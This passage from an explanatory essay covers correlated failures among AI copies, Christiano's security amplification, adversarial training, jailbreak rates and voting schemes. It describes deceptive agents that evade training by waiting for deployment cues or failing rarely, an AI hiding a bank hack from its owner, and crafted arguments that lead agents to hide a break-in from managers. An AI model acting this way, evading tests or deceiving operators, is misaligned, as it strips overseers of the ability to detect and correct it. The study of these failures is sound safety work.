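The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each received 15 sets of example data for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each student so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

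Each program was very reliable on its own. Twenty-three of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed, and the other four succeeded on more than 99%. But several programs failed together far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight of them failed. If failures had been independent, the chance of eight or more programs failing on the same input at least once in a million cases would have been only about one in 5,000, even if every program had failed 1% of the time, which is worse than any of them did.

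Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes on the same hard problem, even if they work alone. When asked which parts were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

The experiment used students and one small problem, so we can't infer from it how strongly other programs' failures depend on each other. It also counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 results was wrong, although only the launch decision mattered in practice. Two programs could therefore fail together without both making the wrong launch decision. Still, the experiment shows that very reliable components, built separately, can fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent.

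A builder can reduce the dependence by having the versions developed with different methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case and finds that simultaneous failures become less likely. If two methods have trouble with different inputs, one program is likely to succeed where the other fails. In the ideal case, three agents might each always fail on 1% of inputs, with no overlap. With q = 0, a vote among them would never fail, while a vote among three copies of one agent would fail 1% of the time.

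Copies of one AI model are less diverse than the students' programs, because they have the same training and differ only in the random sampling of their answers. If a conventional program gives a wrong answer on some input, running it three times gives the same wrong answer three times. Running several copies of a model helps only to the extent that random sampling leads some of them to a good answer.

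### Language models that fail together

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and on a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Sharing a provider or an architecture (a model's basic design) made models' errors more alike, and larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors.

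The 60% applies only to cases where both models are wrong, so it doesn't estimate c, which is how often a second sample is wrong when the first is. For a vote on plans, c matters more because two bad agents can approve each other's plans even if the plans differ.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with capability in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured how similar models are by the overlap in their mistakes. Across more than 130 models, mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs*. Models that acted as judges also preferred models whose mistakes resembled their own. If copies of one model show the same preference, they may readily approve each other's good proposals in a vote, but they may also approve each other's mistakes.

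The most direct measurement for copies of one model comes from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026). The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and gave 18,000 tasks to pairs of agents, with the first agent passing its work to the second. An ordinary program, not an AI model, checked whether each agent broke any of its task's strict rules. The first agent was always mistral-small-24b, a fairly small language model. The second was another copy of it, a different model from the same company, or a model from a different company. Each pairing received 6,000 tasks.

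| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Second fails when the first has failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 36% | 92% | 784 |
| Different model, same company | 39% | 51% | 38% | 97% | 131 |
| Different company | 38% | 37% | 33% | 87% | 107 |

If the two copies had failed independently, both would have failed on about 15% of tasks instead of 36%. On tasks where at least one copy failed, both failed 90% of the time.

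The 97% in the second row is misleading because that model was weaker and failed on half of all tasks. The odds ratio accounts for that high failure rate. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded, so independent agents would have a ratio of 1. Switching to a different model greatly reduced this ratio, but the dependence remained very strong. Switching to a different company as well made no reliable difference.

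In this experiment, the second agent received the first one's work and might have failed because that work was bad, so the copies weren't separate samples on the same input. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran groups in which agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. When at least one of two such copies of the same model failed a task, both failed it 83–85% of the time. The two copies had nearly equal failure rates, so this corresponds to a repeat-failure probability c of about 0.91. A vote among three copies could then remove at most 9% of the failures.

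We can't apply that figure to corrigibility failures. The agents broke rules on nearly 40% of tasks, so c would have been close to 0.4 even if failures were independent. Many of the tasks may have been too hard for the model, in which case we would expect it to fail repeatedly. An agent can also break a rule without trying to deceive an operator.

A smaller run in the same study had rarer failures. A Grok model did the first part of 1,901 tasks and failed on 33 of them (1.7%). The published rates imply that the second agent, still mistral-small-24b, also failed on all 33, though it failed on only 6% of tasks overall. Failures can evidently remain strongly dependent when they are rare, but these agents did pass work to each other, and 33 cases is a small sample.

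Nobody has published a comparable estimate of c for failures that occur once in a million answers, and its value is hard to guess. Training might remove every failure that appears regularly and leave only unlucky random choices, which would make c small. It might instead leave failures on strange inputs that nobody thought to test, in which case c could be close to 1.

Combining different safeguards instead of copies runs into the same difficulty. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail together, ten are no better than one. Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques, including iterated amplification, and seven conditions that might make them fail, such as AI systems learning early in training to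 pretend to be aligned. They tentatively concluded that many of these conditions affect several techniques at once, although the techniques also differ considerably. They relied on theoretical analysis because nobody can yet count how often such techniques fail together in powerful systems.

Communication between copies can create further dependence, even if the copies would fail independently when working alone. Every message from one copy is an input to the others, and p(x) may be high for some messages. Suppose a thousand copies each fail once in a million calls. Without communication, two or more fail in about one group in two million, as before, but one fails in about one group in a thousand. If that copy can write a message that makes each reader fail half of the time, about 500 of the others will fail too. A majority of the group, or nearly a majority, then fails about two thousand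 times as often as even two copies would have failed without the message.

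## Making dangerous inputs harder to find

When most copies of an agent fail on the same input, taking a vote makes matters slightly worse, so a builder needs another way to deal with such inputs. Christiano proposed one, security amplification, in October 2016, the same month he posed reliability amplification. The problem is to use a given agent to build a system for which it is harder to find inputs that are likely to cause failure, which he calls attacks.

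He preferred to measure security by how hard it is to find an attack, rather than by how many inputs are attacks. Suppose one message in a trillion makes an agent fail. This is tolerable if an attacker has to try messages blindly, but not if the message is an argument that any clever person would think of within a day. If each round of security amplification multiplied the difficulty by some factor, attacks would soon be too hard for anyone to find.

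Christiano worried most about weaknesses that an agent inherits from people. Trickery, threats and strange situations can make people behave surprisingly badly, and an agent that imitates them well will too. He hoped to alternate security amplification with distillation, so that each new agent would inherit fewer of these weaknesses than the last. This wouldn't remove faults that the learning process introduces, so he also looked at ways to train agents against the worst case.

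### Reading a message in pieces

Christiano's candidate for security amplification was meta-execution, which answers a question using many agents, each of which sees only a small part of the input and reasoning. In ALBA, it adds a layer on top of HCH. The program gives a copy of the agent the question "What should an agent do after receiving this message?" and attaches the message unopened, instead of showing an agent the message and waiting for its reaction. As in HCH, the copy then opens parts of the attachment and questions other copies. The whole task has a fixed limit, such as a billion operations.

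In one of his examples, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Suppose an intruder sends the agent that guards a company's network the message "The night guard is not playing solitaire". A single agent would read it and fail. Under meta-execution, the message might pass through these steps:

1. A copy learns that the attachment is a string of characters. It has other copies find the spaces, and gets back a list of seven unopened words.
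2. A separate copy opens each word and answers questions about it. The copy with the last word can explain that it names a card game, but doesn't know which words came before.
3. Another copy works out the structure of the sentence by asking about the words. It writes down that person [a] is not doing activity [b], where [a] and [b] are again unopened attachments.
4. A last copy asks whether it matters to the network that [a] is not doing [b]. It hears that it doesn't, and replies that nobody needs to act.

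The group understood the sentence, although no copy saw the three dangerous words together. The group also didn't need to know that the words were dangerous. Christiano insisted on this because a defender who has to discover each weakness before fixing it will lose to a smarter attacker.

Reading each word of a thousand-word message separately would take a lot of computation, but the builder can spread the work over several rounds of security amplification. The first round splits sentences into words. After distillation, the new agent can read whole sentences more safely, so the next round only has to split a long message into sentences.

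### How random behaviour makes a vote useful

Some attacks would get past this defence. An attacker who knows how the group works could write a message that leads a copy to produce the dangerous phrase, for example when it summarises the message for another copy. In a harder version of the example, the agent fails if it merely thinks of the phrase, which it might do after reading "not playing so" and guessing the rest.

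Christiano's answer was that the copies can behave randomly. If a copy always summarises the attacker's message with the three dangerous words, its group fails every time, and a vote among three such groups fails too. If the copy instead picks each word at random from ten equally good alternatives, the phrase appears only once in a thousand attempts. Failures on this message are then rare and random, so a vote can deal with them. If a lone bad group never wins the vote, using three groups reduces the failure rate on this message from one in a thousand to about three in a million. If a lone bad group wins 10% of the time, the rate falls only to about three in ten thousand.

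The attacker must now make the phrase likely despite the random choices. Security amplification has to push the failure rate on an input, p(x), well below one half for every input that anyone can find. Repeated votes can then push it towards zero. Christiano thought that forcing a group to say one particular, very unusual phrase would be much harder than saying it to an agent. He conceded that nothing could help an agent that fails on a common phrase such as "one more".

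As with the order of steps in ALBA, voting early works better than voting late. Suppose a task has a thousand such messages, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a failure, and any failure spoils the task. Without a vote, the task fails 63% of the time. A single vote at the end, among three groups that each did the whole task, would raise this to 69%. Voting on every message would reduce it to about 0.3%, if a lone bad group never wins.

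A group that repeats the dangerous phrase while arguing for its proposal could make the other two fail as well, so the groups would have to pass each other unopened attachments and examine them piece by piece, which slows each vote.

### Whether the pieces are safer than the whole

Splitting a question helps only if the pieces are less likely to contain an attack. To argue that they are, Christiano needed a measure of how complex a question is. He imagined picking a question at random by any method that isn't actively malicious, such as typing random characters or asking about something in his own life. Half of the time, he would pick a larger question at random and then pick one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, then the complexity of Q is

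k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and each additional bit means a question is half as likely. A question that comes up once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a hundred million draws has about 27.

Smaller questions tend to be simpler because many larger questions lead to the same smaller one. For instance, "when did [a] happen?" comes up in working out whether [a] caused the Great Depression, and also in working out whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Suppose that the larger questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on all lead to the smaller question Q′, and that each of them leads to N smaller questions. Then

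µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

The factor of 2 is there because Christiano picks a question this way only half the time. So Q′ is simpler than Q₁ if Q₁ contributes no more than 1/(2N) of the sum.

If N is 16, this share is 1/32, so the smaller question has to leave out about five bits of information about the larger one. If 320 equally likely questions lead to Q′, then Q′ is at least ten times as likely as any of them. If only 16 do, the formula doesn't guarantee that Q′ is simpler. Unopened attachments help because they keep details that would reveal the larger question out of the smaller one.

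Suppose the simplest attack on a single agent has a complexity of 40 bits, and the group can split every question of more than 30 bits into simpler ones. The group can then keep splitting any question until each piece is below 40 bits and so too simple to be an attack. An attack on the group therefore has to be more complex than an attack on one agent. Each time the builder makes a new group out of such groups, the simplest attack becomes more complex, until nobody can find one.

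For this to work, the questions that are too simple to split must all be safe, and Christiano thought that people could test this. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. They would need 50 years to write 100 million random questions, but Christiano guessed that with a little deliberate searching, people would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling. In a year, ten people would then find as many attacks as they would with between 20 million and 2 billion random questions.

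He said he felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) wouldn't contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He wasn't sure where in between the attacks would begin.

Passing such a test doesn't rule out dangerous inputs. If an attack comes up on average once in 10⁸ draws, 10⁸ random draws have a 37% chance of missing it. A question that causes failure only once in a thousand attempts will probably pass the test even if it is drawn. A vote can reduce the risk from these occasional failures, but not the risk that the draws miss a rare attack.

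Splitting may also take a lot of computation. Suppose that each split produces 16 pieces, each only ten times as likely as the original. Raising the probability from one in 10³⁰ to one in 10⁸ then takes 22 splits and about 3 × 10²⁶ pieces. If each split makes the pieces a million times as likely, four splits and 65,536 pieces are enough. Distillation between rounds would avoid most of the computation in the first case, but the builder would then have to keep new weaknesses out of each distilled agent.

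Christiano was certain that his definition of complexity wasn't the right one. A better definition would guarantee that no small set of subquestions comes only from a small set of questions. Otherwise, an attacker could steer the group into a small set of questions whose subquestions are as dangerous as the questions themselves. He left finding such a definition as an open problem.

### Attacks that may survive splitting

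An argument can be dangerous without containing a dangerous phrase. Suppose an intruder sends a group of agents a long argument for hiding a break-in from the company's managers, and it will convince any agent that reads it. At some point, the group has to decide whether the argument is sound.

Christiano suggested that copies could evaluate an argument abstractly. A copy would ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], instead of reading the step and consulting its intuition, and other copies would work out how to check this. Others would then read a record of the check and judge whether it should have convinced anyone. If they say no, the group rejects the argument.

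But an attacker might construct an argument that remains convincing at every level. It would convince the first copies, the record of their reasoning would convince the next ones, and so on. Further splitting would not help, so the difficulty of finding such an argument would limit how secure the system could become.

Christiano had trouble thinking of a plainly wrong argument with this property, and wasn't sure he should call an argument unreasonable if it survives this much scrutiny. This is reassuring only if the levels don't all accept the same false premise, which they might, since every level consists of copies of the same agent. He thought it more likely, though, that the copies couldn't evaluate arguments abstractly and would have to read them directly.

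Christiano had a similar worry about judgements that people can't explain. Someone may answer a question within twenty seconds and have nothing to add, and a disturbing thought experiment may lead the same person to answer irrationally. An attacker could make the whole decision depend on that one answer. Christiano hoped that changes to the surrounding argument would make this harder. For example, the group could ask the question in several ways and compare the answers.

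A commenter on Christiano's 2018 prize contest objected that a group can go wrong even if no copy sees anything harmful. Meta-execution can carry out any computation a computer can, so a message might work like a disguised program that the group runs step by step without any copy recognising what it does. The commenter credited William Saunders with the point that copies with a narrow view may be worse at noticing such a message. Ordinary software can often handle a hostile file without running it, so the group wouldn't necessarily run the hidden program. But Christiano's complexity measure can't rule out this failure, because it covers only the questions that individual copies see.

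### Abilities that can't be split

Splitting also takes away abilities. In an example that Christiano credits to the computer engineer Wei Dai, a translator has learned to translate English into French by studying many sentences. The translator can't explain most of this knowledge and can use it only by reading a whole sentence. If a group splits the sentence among copies that each see one word, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system may have no knowledge of French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary.

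Christiano proposed to accept this loss. In effect, he would replace the human overseer with one who can answer only the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily intelligent and recover lost skills by learning from outside sources, such as books or experts.

Wei Dai replied in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that corrigibility itself might be one of the lost abilities. When he tries to be helpful and keep someone in control, he builds a picture of that person, works out what they mean, and balances their request against their values. He can't fully explain how he does this. An overseer who sees only small pieces would take requests too literally and misread ambiguous ones without noticing. Learning these skills from other people later wouldn't help, because an attack may still corrupt those people if the system learns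 in large pieces, and the system still misses what they know if it learns in small ones.

In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai gave the example of an AI that, when asked to make money, secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know its owner would object. Christiano answered that this would be a failure of competence, and that the AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the hacking because it knew its owner would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened the usual ways of keeping its owner informed. He agreed that a small set of simple reasoning steps couldn't reliably detect ambiguity, but he hoped it could avoid deliberately working against its operator and would get better at understanding people as the system grew.

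Wei Dai then said that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano accepted some of the blame and called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work. A misread request is an honest mistake, so it doesn't count towards ε. But it can still lead an AI to rob a bank, so the objection counts against the system's usefulness even if the system stays corrigible.

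Wei Dai also asked why such a system would need people. If each person handles only tiny pieces, they act like transistors in a computer, and the builder might as well write the program directly. Christiano replied that people can do much more with a small input than hand-written rules can. He added that even if somebody found the right program, it might be impossibly slow, and iterated amplification could train a fast approximation of it.

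Another participant in the discussion wondered whether copies could see enough to produce good results without being too open to attack. Copies that see more may be more competent but also less safe, and nobody has shown that an intermediate amount of information makes them both competent and safe enough.

Christiano experimented with meta-execution in 2016 in a programming project called dwimmer. This made him more optimistic about the idea, though he was unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming soon. He warned that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it made a system more secure. He later wrote in a note added to his original post that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution alone clearly couldn't work. A reader later searched the forum LessWrong for both terms and found only one passing reference from the previous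 three years.

### Training against the worst case

The alternative is to train the agent until it no longer fails on dangerous inputs. In February 2018, Christiano discussed three ways to do this, all of which assume an overseer that can recognise a harmful output on sight. He hoped to build such an overseer through capability amplification, so that it would be smarter than the agent being trained.

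In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the agent fails, and the builder trains the agent to handle them. The adversary may not find all of these inputs. In Christiano's example, the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, so a year of searching finds about 24 failures. If the agent meets a thousand times as many situations in use as it did in testing, it will run into about ten more.

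Some failures may be impossible to find in this way. An agent could behave well until it sees the solution to an unsolved mathematical puzzle. The adversary can't produce that solution, but the agent may eventually encounter it. Christiano therefore suggested letting the adversary describe a dangerous situation without producing an example. The builder can then estimate the risk by multiplying the probability that the situation arises by the probability that the agent would fail in it. Since nobody can run the agent on an input that doesn't exist, the builder has to estimate the second probability by understanding how the agent works.

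Rohin Shah thought the adversary might succeed if it had enough extra information, but that it would be very hard to know that it had succeeded. The builder would need a strong argument that the search had found every problem.

Verification tries to prove that no input makes the agent fail. This requires a precise definition of failure, which nobody has for corrigibility. Christiano suggested using a slow but trustworthy model of the overseer as the definition, and proving that a faster agent never does anything this model would reject. Shah replied that proofs usually require evaluating the definition a huge number of times, which would take a great deal of computation with a slow model. Christiano answered that the computation might be modest if the property is easy to satisfy. For example, refusing to sabotage a network may take far less skill than defending it. Shah agreed that the amount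 of computation wasn't always prohibitive.

The third approach is transparency, which means looking inside the agent to see how it reaches its decisions. Christiano gave the analogy of aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans might always cooperate when tested, but if the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans cooperate only out of fear and would escape at the first opportunity.

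Christiano argued that an agent needs intelligence to sabotage something cleverly, and that training creates intelligence only in parts of the agent that do some work during training. So the parts that could cause a clever failure should be visible when the agent runs on ordinary training data. Shah first thought this assumed that agents can't behave intelligently in new situations, but Christiano clarified that the same parts may keep working there. Shah still expected transparency to provide extra safety rather than a guarantee, because it probably won't reveal every failure in a form that people understand.

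If the builder repeatedly trains away every failure that transparency reveals inside the agent, the remaining failures may be ones that nobody can understand. Christiano thought that a builder who found even one potential catastrophe through transparency should treat it as a near miss and rework the project.

### Failure rates after such training

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested adversarial training on a deliberately simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce an injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, rejected sentences that seemed to break this rule, and the first model tried again until the classifier accepted one. An injury that the classifier let through counted as a catastrophe.

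The researchers, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training, which added nearly 19,000 examples meant to fool it. Paid contractors wrote about 6,400 of these, most with the help of software. The language model GPT-3 produced the rest by paraphrasing the contractors' examples. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed an ordinary example for each one they added.

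Adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a new failure. The average rose from 13 minutes to 26 with software tools, and from 20 minutes to 44 without them. The remaining failures were also less blatant, and more often implied an injury than described one. Security amplification aims to make failures harder to find, and these times measure that directly, but even 44 minutes is very little protection against a determined attacker.

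On ordinary story text, the training made no measurable difference. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. They missed so few mostly because of a very strict threshold, which made each classifier reject about a quarter of harmless examples. Surprisingly, human judges still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for much higher reliability.

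More recent systems are better protected, but their failure rates are still far from one in a million. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that screen the questions people ask a language model and its answers. On a sample of prompts from people who had been trying to get harmful answers, a model without safety training failed about 16% of the time. Safety training reduced this only to about 14%. A classifier on the questions reduced it to 2%, and adding a second one on the answers reduced it to 0.5%.

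An attack success rate of 0.5% protects well against someone who tries once, but if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 139 attempts. The follow-up work, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), therefore also measures how many serious weaknesses testers find per thousand queries and how many hours they need to find one. These measures are closer to Christiano's idea of security than the share of prompts that succeed.

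Newer models aren't always harder to attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the most effective family of attacks succeeded in 11% of attempts against the language model Opus 4.8. At that rate, six independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. An automated attacker found the failures within days, without help from a human expert. Fable 5 did much better, but a minor update, Fable 5.1, lost most of the improvement. So a builder can't assume that a new agent is as secure as the one it replaces, which is a serious problem for a scheme that distils a new agent in every round. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that such tests regularly miss failures before a system goes into use.

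These studies measure how often models give harmful answers to people who ask for them, not how often agents turn against their operators. A model can be tricked into a harmful answer while trying to help the person it is talking to, so corrigibility failures may be much rarer. They could also be harder to measure, because an agent that is deceiving its operator has a reason to hide the deception.

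### Whether perfect training would make voting unnecessary

If "perfect" training means that no failures remain, a vote is unnecessary. But training might achieve something weaker, where no input makes failure likely but every input still carries a small risk. A vote would be most useful in that case. If a lone bad copy never wins, the vote could reduce a risk of one in a thousand on every input to about three in a million.

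Adversarial training is poorly suited to removing such small risks. Ziegler described two ways a deceptive agent could get through training. It could wait for an input that shows it is no longer in training, which is the kind of input an adversary tries to imitate. Or it could fail at random, so rarely that it probably never fails during testing. For example, an agent that fails once in a million calls has a 90% chance of getting through 100,000 test calls without a failure. If people then call it 100 million times, it will fail about a hundred times.

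An adversary looking for this second kind of failure would have to try the same input repeatedly. A failure rate of one in a thousand on a single input takes a few thousand tries to detect, but a rate of three in a million takes hundreds of thousands. A builder who can rely on the vote therefore needs to test each input only a few thousand times, but still has to work out which inputs to test.

The builder could try to remove random failures by making the agent always give its most probable answer. Each input would then either always cause a failure or never cause one, and perfect training would only have to remove the inputs that always do. But any attack that training missed would work every time, and the copies in a meta-executing group could no longer protect themselves by varying their words.

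## Voting and repeated checking in tests with language models

Nearly all tests of redundancy in language models count wrong or unsafe answers, not failures of corrigibility. An illegal move in a puzzle, for example, is usually an unintentional mistake. But these tests do show whether votes among copies of a real model follow the formulas for independent failures, and on which inputs they don't.

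### A vote at each of a million steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^D − 1 moves with D disks, or 1,048,575 with 20. Leading models at the time could usually write out a full solution for up to five or six disks, but almost never for many more.

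Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate call, with a vote on each:

1. A program gives a fresh copy of the model the positions of the disks, the previous move and a fixed strategy for choosing the next one.
2. The copy returns one move and the positions that result from it.
3. The program discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or breaks the required format, and asks again.
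4. It keeps collecting answers until one of them has k more votes than any other, and passes the winning positions on to the next step.

The third rule exists because long or badly formatted answers tended to come from copies whose reasoning had gone wrong. In one such answer, a copy misread the positions early on, then repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

To see how well the lead rule works, suppose each answer is right with probability p and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. Suppose also that the right answer wins after j wrong votes and k + j right ones. If every vote in that sequence went the other way, the wrong answer would win instead, and this is less likely by a factor of (p/(1−p))^k, whatever j is. The right answer therefore wins with probability

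p^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k)

and a task of L steps succeeds with probability

[1 + ((1−p)/p)^k]^(−L)

The table shows what this requires for a 95% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

| Errors in single answers | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

If 0.1% of answers are wrong, a task a thousand times longer needs a lead of four instead of three. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of L. Voting until one answer leads by two usually takes two answers and fails with probability of about ε², while a majority vote among three always takes three answers and fails with probability of about 3ε².

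The actual run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, with a lead of three, and made no mistakes. The model got about one in a thousand single answers of normal length wrong, so without voting it would have made about a thousand mistakes. A flawless run of this length can't rule out an error rate of up to about three in a million per step, but that rate would be several hundred times lower than the rate for single answers, for about three times as many calls. A more advanced model, o3-mini, made fewer errors but would have cost more overall.

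Voting on single steps matters as much as the voting rule. If one call had to write out 10,000 moves, only about one answer in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and the program would wait a very long time for matching votes. The same reason for voting early applied to the order of steps in ALBA.

The puzzle avoids the agreement problem because each step has exactly one right answer. Good copies vote for the same move without discussing it, and a bad copy has no chance to persuade them. The lead rule wouldn't help in Christiano's example of 99 good answers and one bad one.

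A smaller experiment by Meyerson and colleagues came closer to Christiano's vote. Some copies proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into simpler ones, and others voted for one of the proposals, so voters no longer had to produce the same proposal themselves. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. But a bad way to split a multiplication problem is probably easier to recognise than a subtly bad plan for a network.

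### One step that took 18 votes

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. This is weaker evidence of independent errors than it seems. At one error per thousand steps, each run would contain only about ten errors, so finding no repeats is consistent with up to about a one-in-four chance that the model fails again on a step it got wrong once.

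The full run showed some dependence between errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps. When the program accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, both were wrong on many more. Discarding such answers removed some of the excess.

Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The third peg held a pile listed from disk 14 at the bottom to disk 2 at the top, and some copies mistook disk 14 for the top disk and put disk 13 on it. The published samples show two versions of this mistake, which make the same illegal move but record the resulting positions differently. Because votes had to match exactly, they counted as different answers. If the program had compared only the moves, the mistake would have had more votes.

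The right answer did win, and its lead kept growing with extra samples. But Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that one step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task. For instance, if copies make the same mistake 60% of the time on some step, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. One such step among a million would make the whole run fail more often than not.

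### Why longer chains need only slightly more votes

The logarithm isn't peculiar to the lead rule. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove a similar result for a plurality vote, in which a fixed number of copies answer and the most common answer wins. They consider a chain of L steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before, and make three assumptions:

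- Repeated answers to the same step are independent.
- At every step, the right answer is more likely than any single wrong answer by at least γ.
- No step has more than A possible wrong answers.

The number of votes needed then follows from a standard bound on averages. After m votes, a particular wrong answer has caught up with the right one with probability at most e^(−mγ²/2). The chain has at most A × L chances for this to happen, so it fails with probability at most A L e^(−mγ²/2). To keep this below δ, it is enough to take

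m = (2/γ²) ln(AL/δ)

votes per step. Each additional vote multiplies the bound by the same factor, whereas a longer chain only adds chances for failure. Suppose the right answer comes up 60% of the time and a single wrong answer 40% of the time, so γ is 0.2. For a 99% chance of success, 1,000 steps need about 576 votes each by this formula, and a million steps need about 921. The bound is generous, and the lead rule would take an average of only about 145 votes per step for the shorter chain.

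The size of γ matters far more than the length of the chain, since halving γ quadruples the number of votes. Zhao and colleagues also prove that no other way of counting answers can avoid this in general. Their proof uses a branching chain in which answers after a wrong turn look as normal as before, so an agent that can't go back can't tell that anything is wrong. Some such chains require at least on the order of γ⁻² log(L/δ) calls per step.

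If an error-free checker examines each answer and the program retries until one passes, the computation needed per step no longer depends on the length of the chain.

Zhao and colleagues tested some of these methods with GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from 2026, on chains of 16 arithmetic steps with very large numbers. The model made an error on 4.9% of steps. At that rate, 45% of chains should succeed, and 51 out of 100 did. On another 100 chains, the work was checked every four steps and resumed from the last accepted result after a rejection, and only one chain failed. This used the equivalent of 25 calls per chain, compared with 16 without checks. However, an ordinary program had first condensed each group of four steps into a single formula for the checker, and few real tasks allow such a shortcut.

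Their sampling data also undermine the theorem's second assumption. Wrong answers were much more common at some points in the chains than at others, so a single error rate didn't describe all the steps. The theorem requires a gap of γ at every step, and no number of votes is enough to make a step reliable if a wrong answer is the most common one there.

### Checkers that reject and retry

When a question has many good answers, a program can have copies of the model judge an answer instead of reproducing it. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), Watts and Sokol call their version repeated checking with regeneration. One copy writes an answer and n others independently approve or reject it. If at least j approve, the program returns the answer. Otherwise it discards the answer and starts again.

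Let b be the share of answers that are bad. Let G be the probability that a good answer gets at least j approvals, and B the same probability for a bad answer. The failure rate is the share of bad answers among those that pass:

bB / (bB + (1−b)G)

If one check costs r times as much as writing one answer, the average cost of an accepted answer is

(1 + nr) / (bB + (1−b)G)

again in units of one answer. The failure rate is lower than b whenever B is smaller than G, so even checkers that are only slightly better than chance help. Christiano's approval vote needs better judges than this because it has to choose among three proposals, and a bad copy can vote for its own. Here the writer has no vote, and a program that likes none of the answers can ask for more.

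Watts and Sokol tested the method on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved an algebra problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model was nearly always right at first, but afterward it gave a wrong answer 62 times out of 100. Checkers approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones. In the second task, a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to trick it. It gave the password away in 11 of 50 attempts. Checkers approved 95% of safe replies and 18% of unsafe ones.

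They used these figures to predict the failure rate in two ways. The simple estimate uses the formula above and treats all bad answers as equally likely to be approved. The second estimate gives each sampled answer its own approval rate, because some bad answers are more convincing than others. They then ran each system with six checkers until it had accepted 1,000 answers.

| | Algebra | Password |
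|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without checks | 62% | 22% |
| Simple estimate with checks | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Second estimate with checks | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured with checks | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Cost, in units of one answer | 6.6 | about 10.8 |

The agreement looks good, but the published predictions don't match the published settings. Watts and Sokol write that an answer needed four approvals out of six. Their formula then predicts failure rates of 3.7% and 0.4%, and it gives the published predictions of 15.5% and 2.2% only if three approvals were enough. The algebra run also accepted about as many answers as would be expected with a threshold of three, so they probably used three. If they used four, the simple estimate was too optimistic by a factor of four on the first task and nine on the second.

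Part of the agreement on the second task is also luck, because two errors partly cancelled out. In the main run, 168 of 1,137 replies (15%) were unsafe, compared with 22% in the sample. But 19% of these unsafe replies got past the checkers, compared with the 8% that the simple estimate implied even with a threshold of three.

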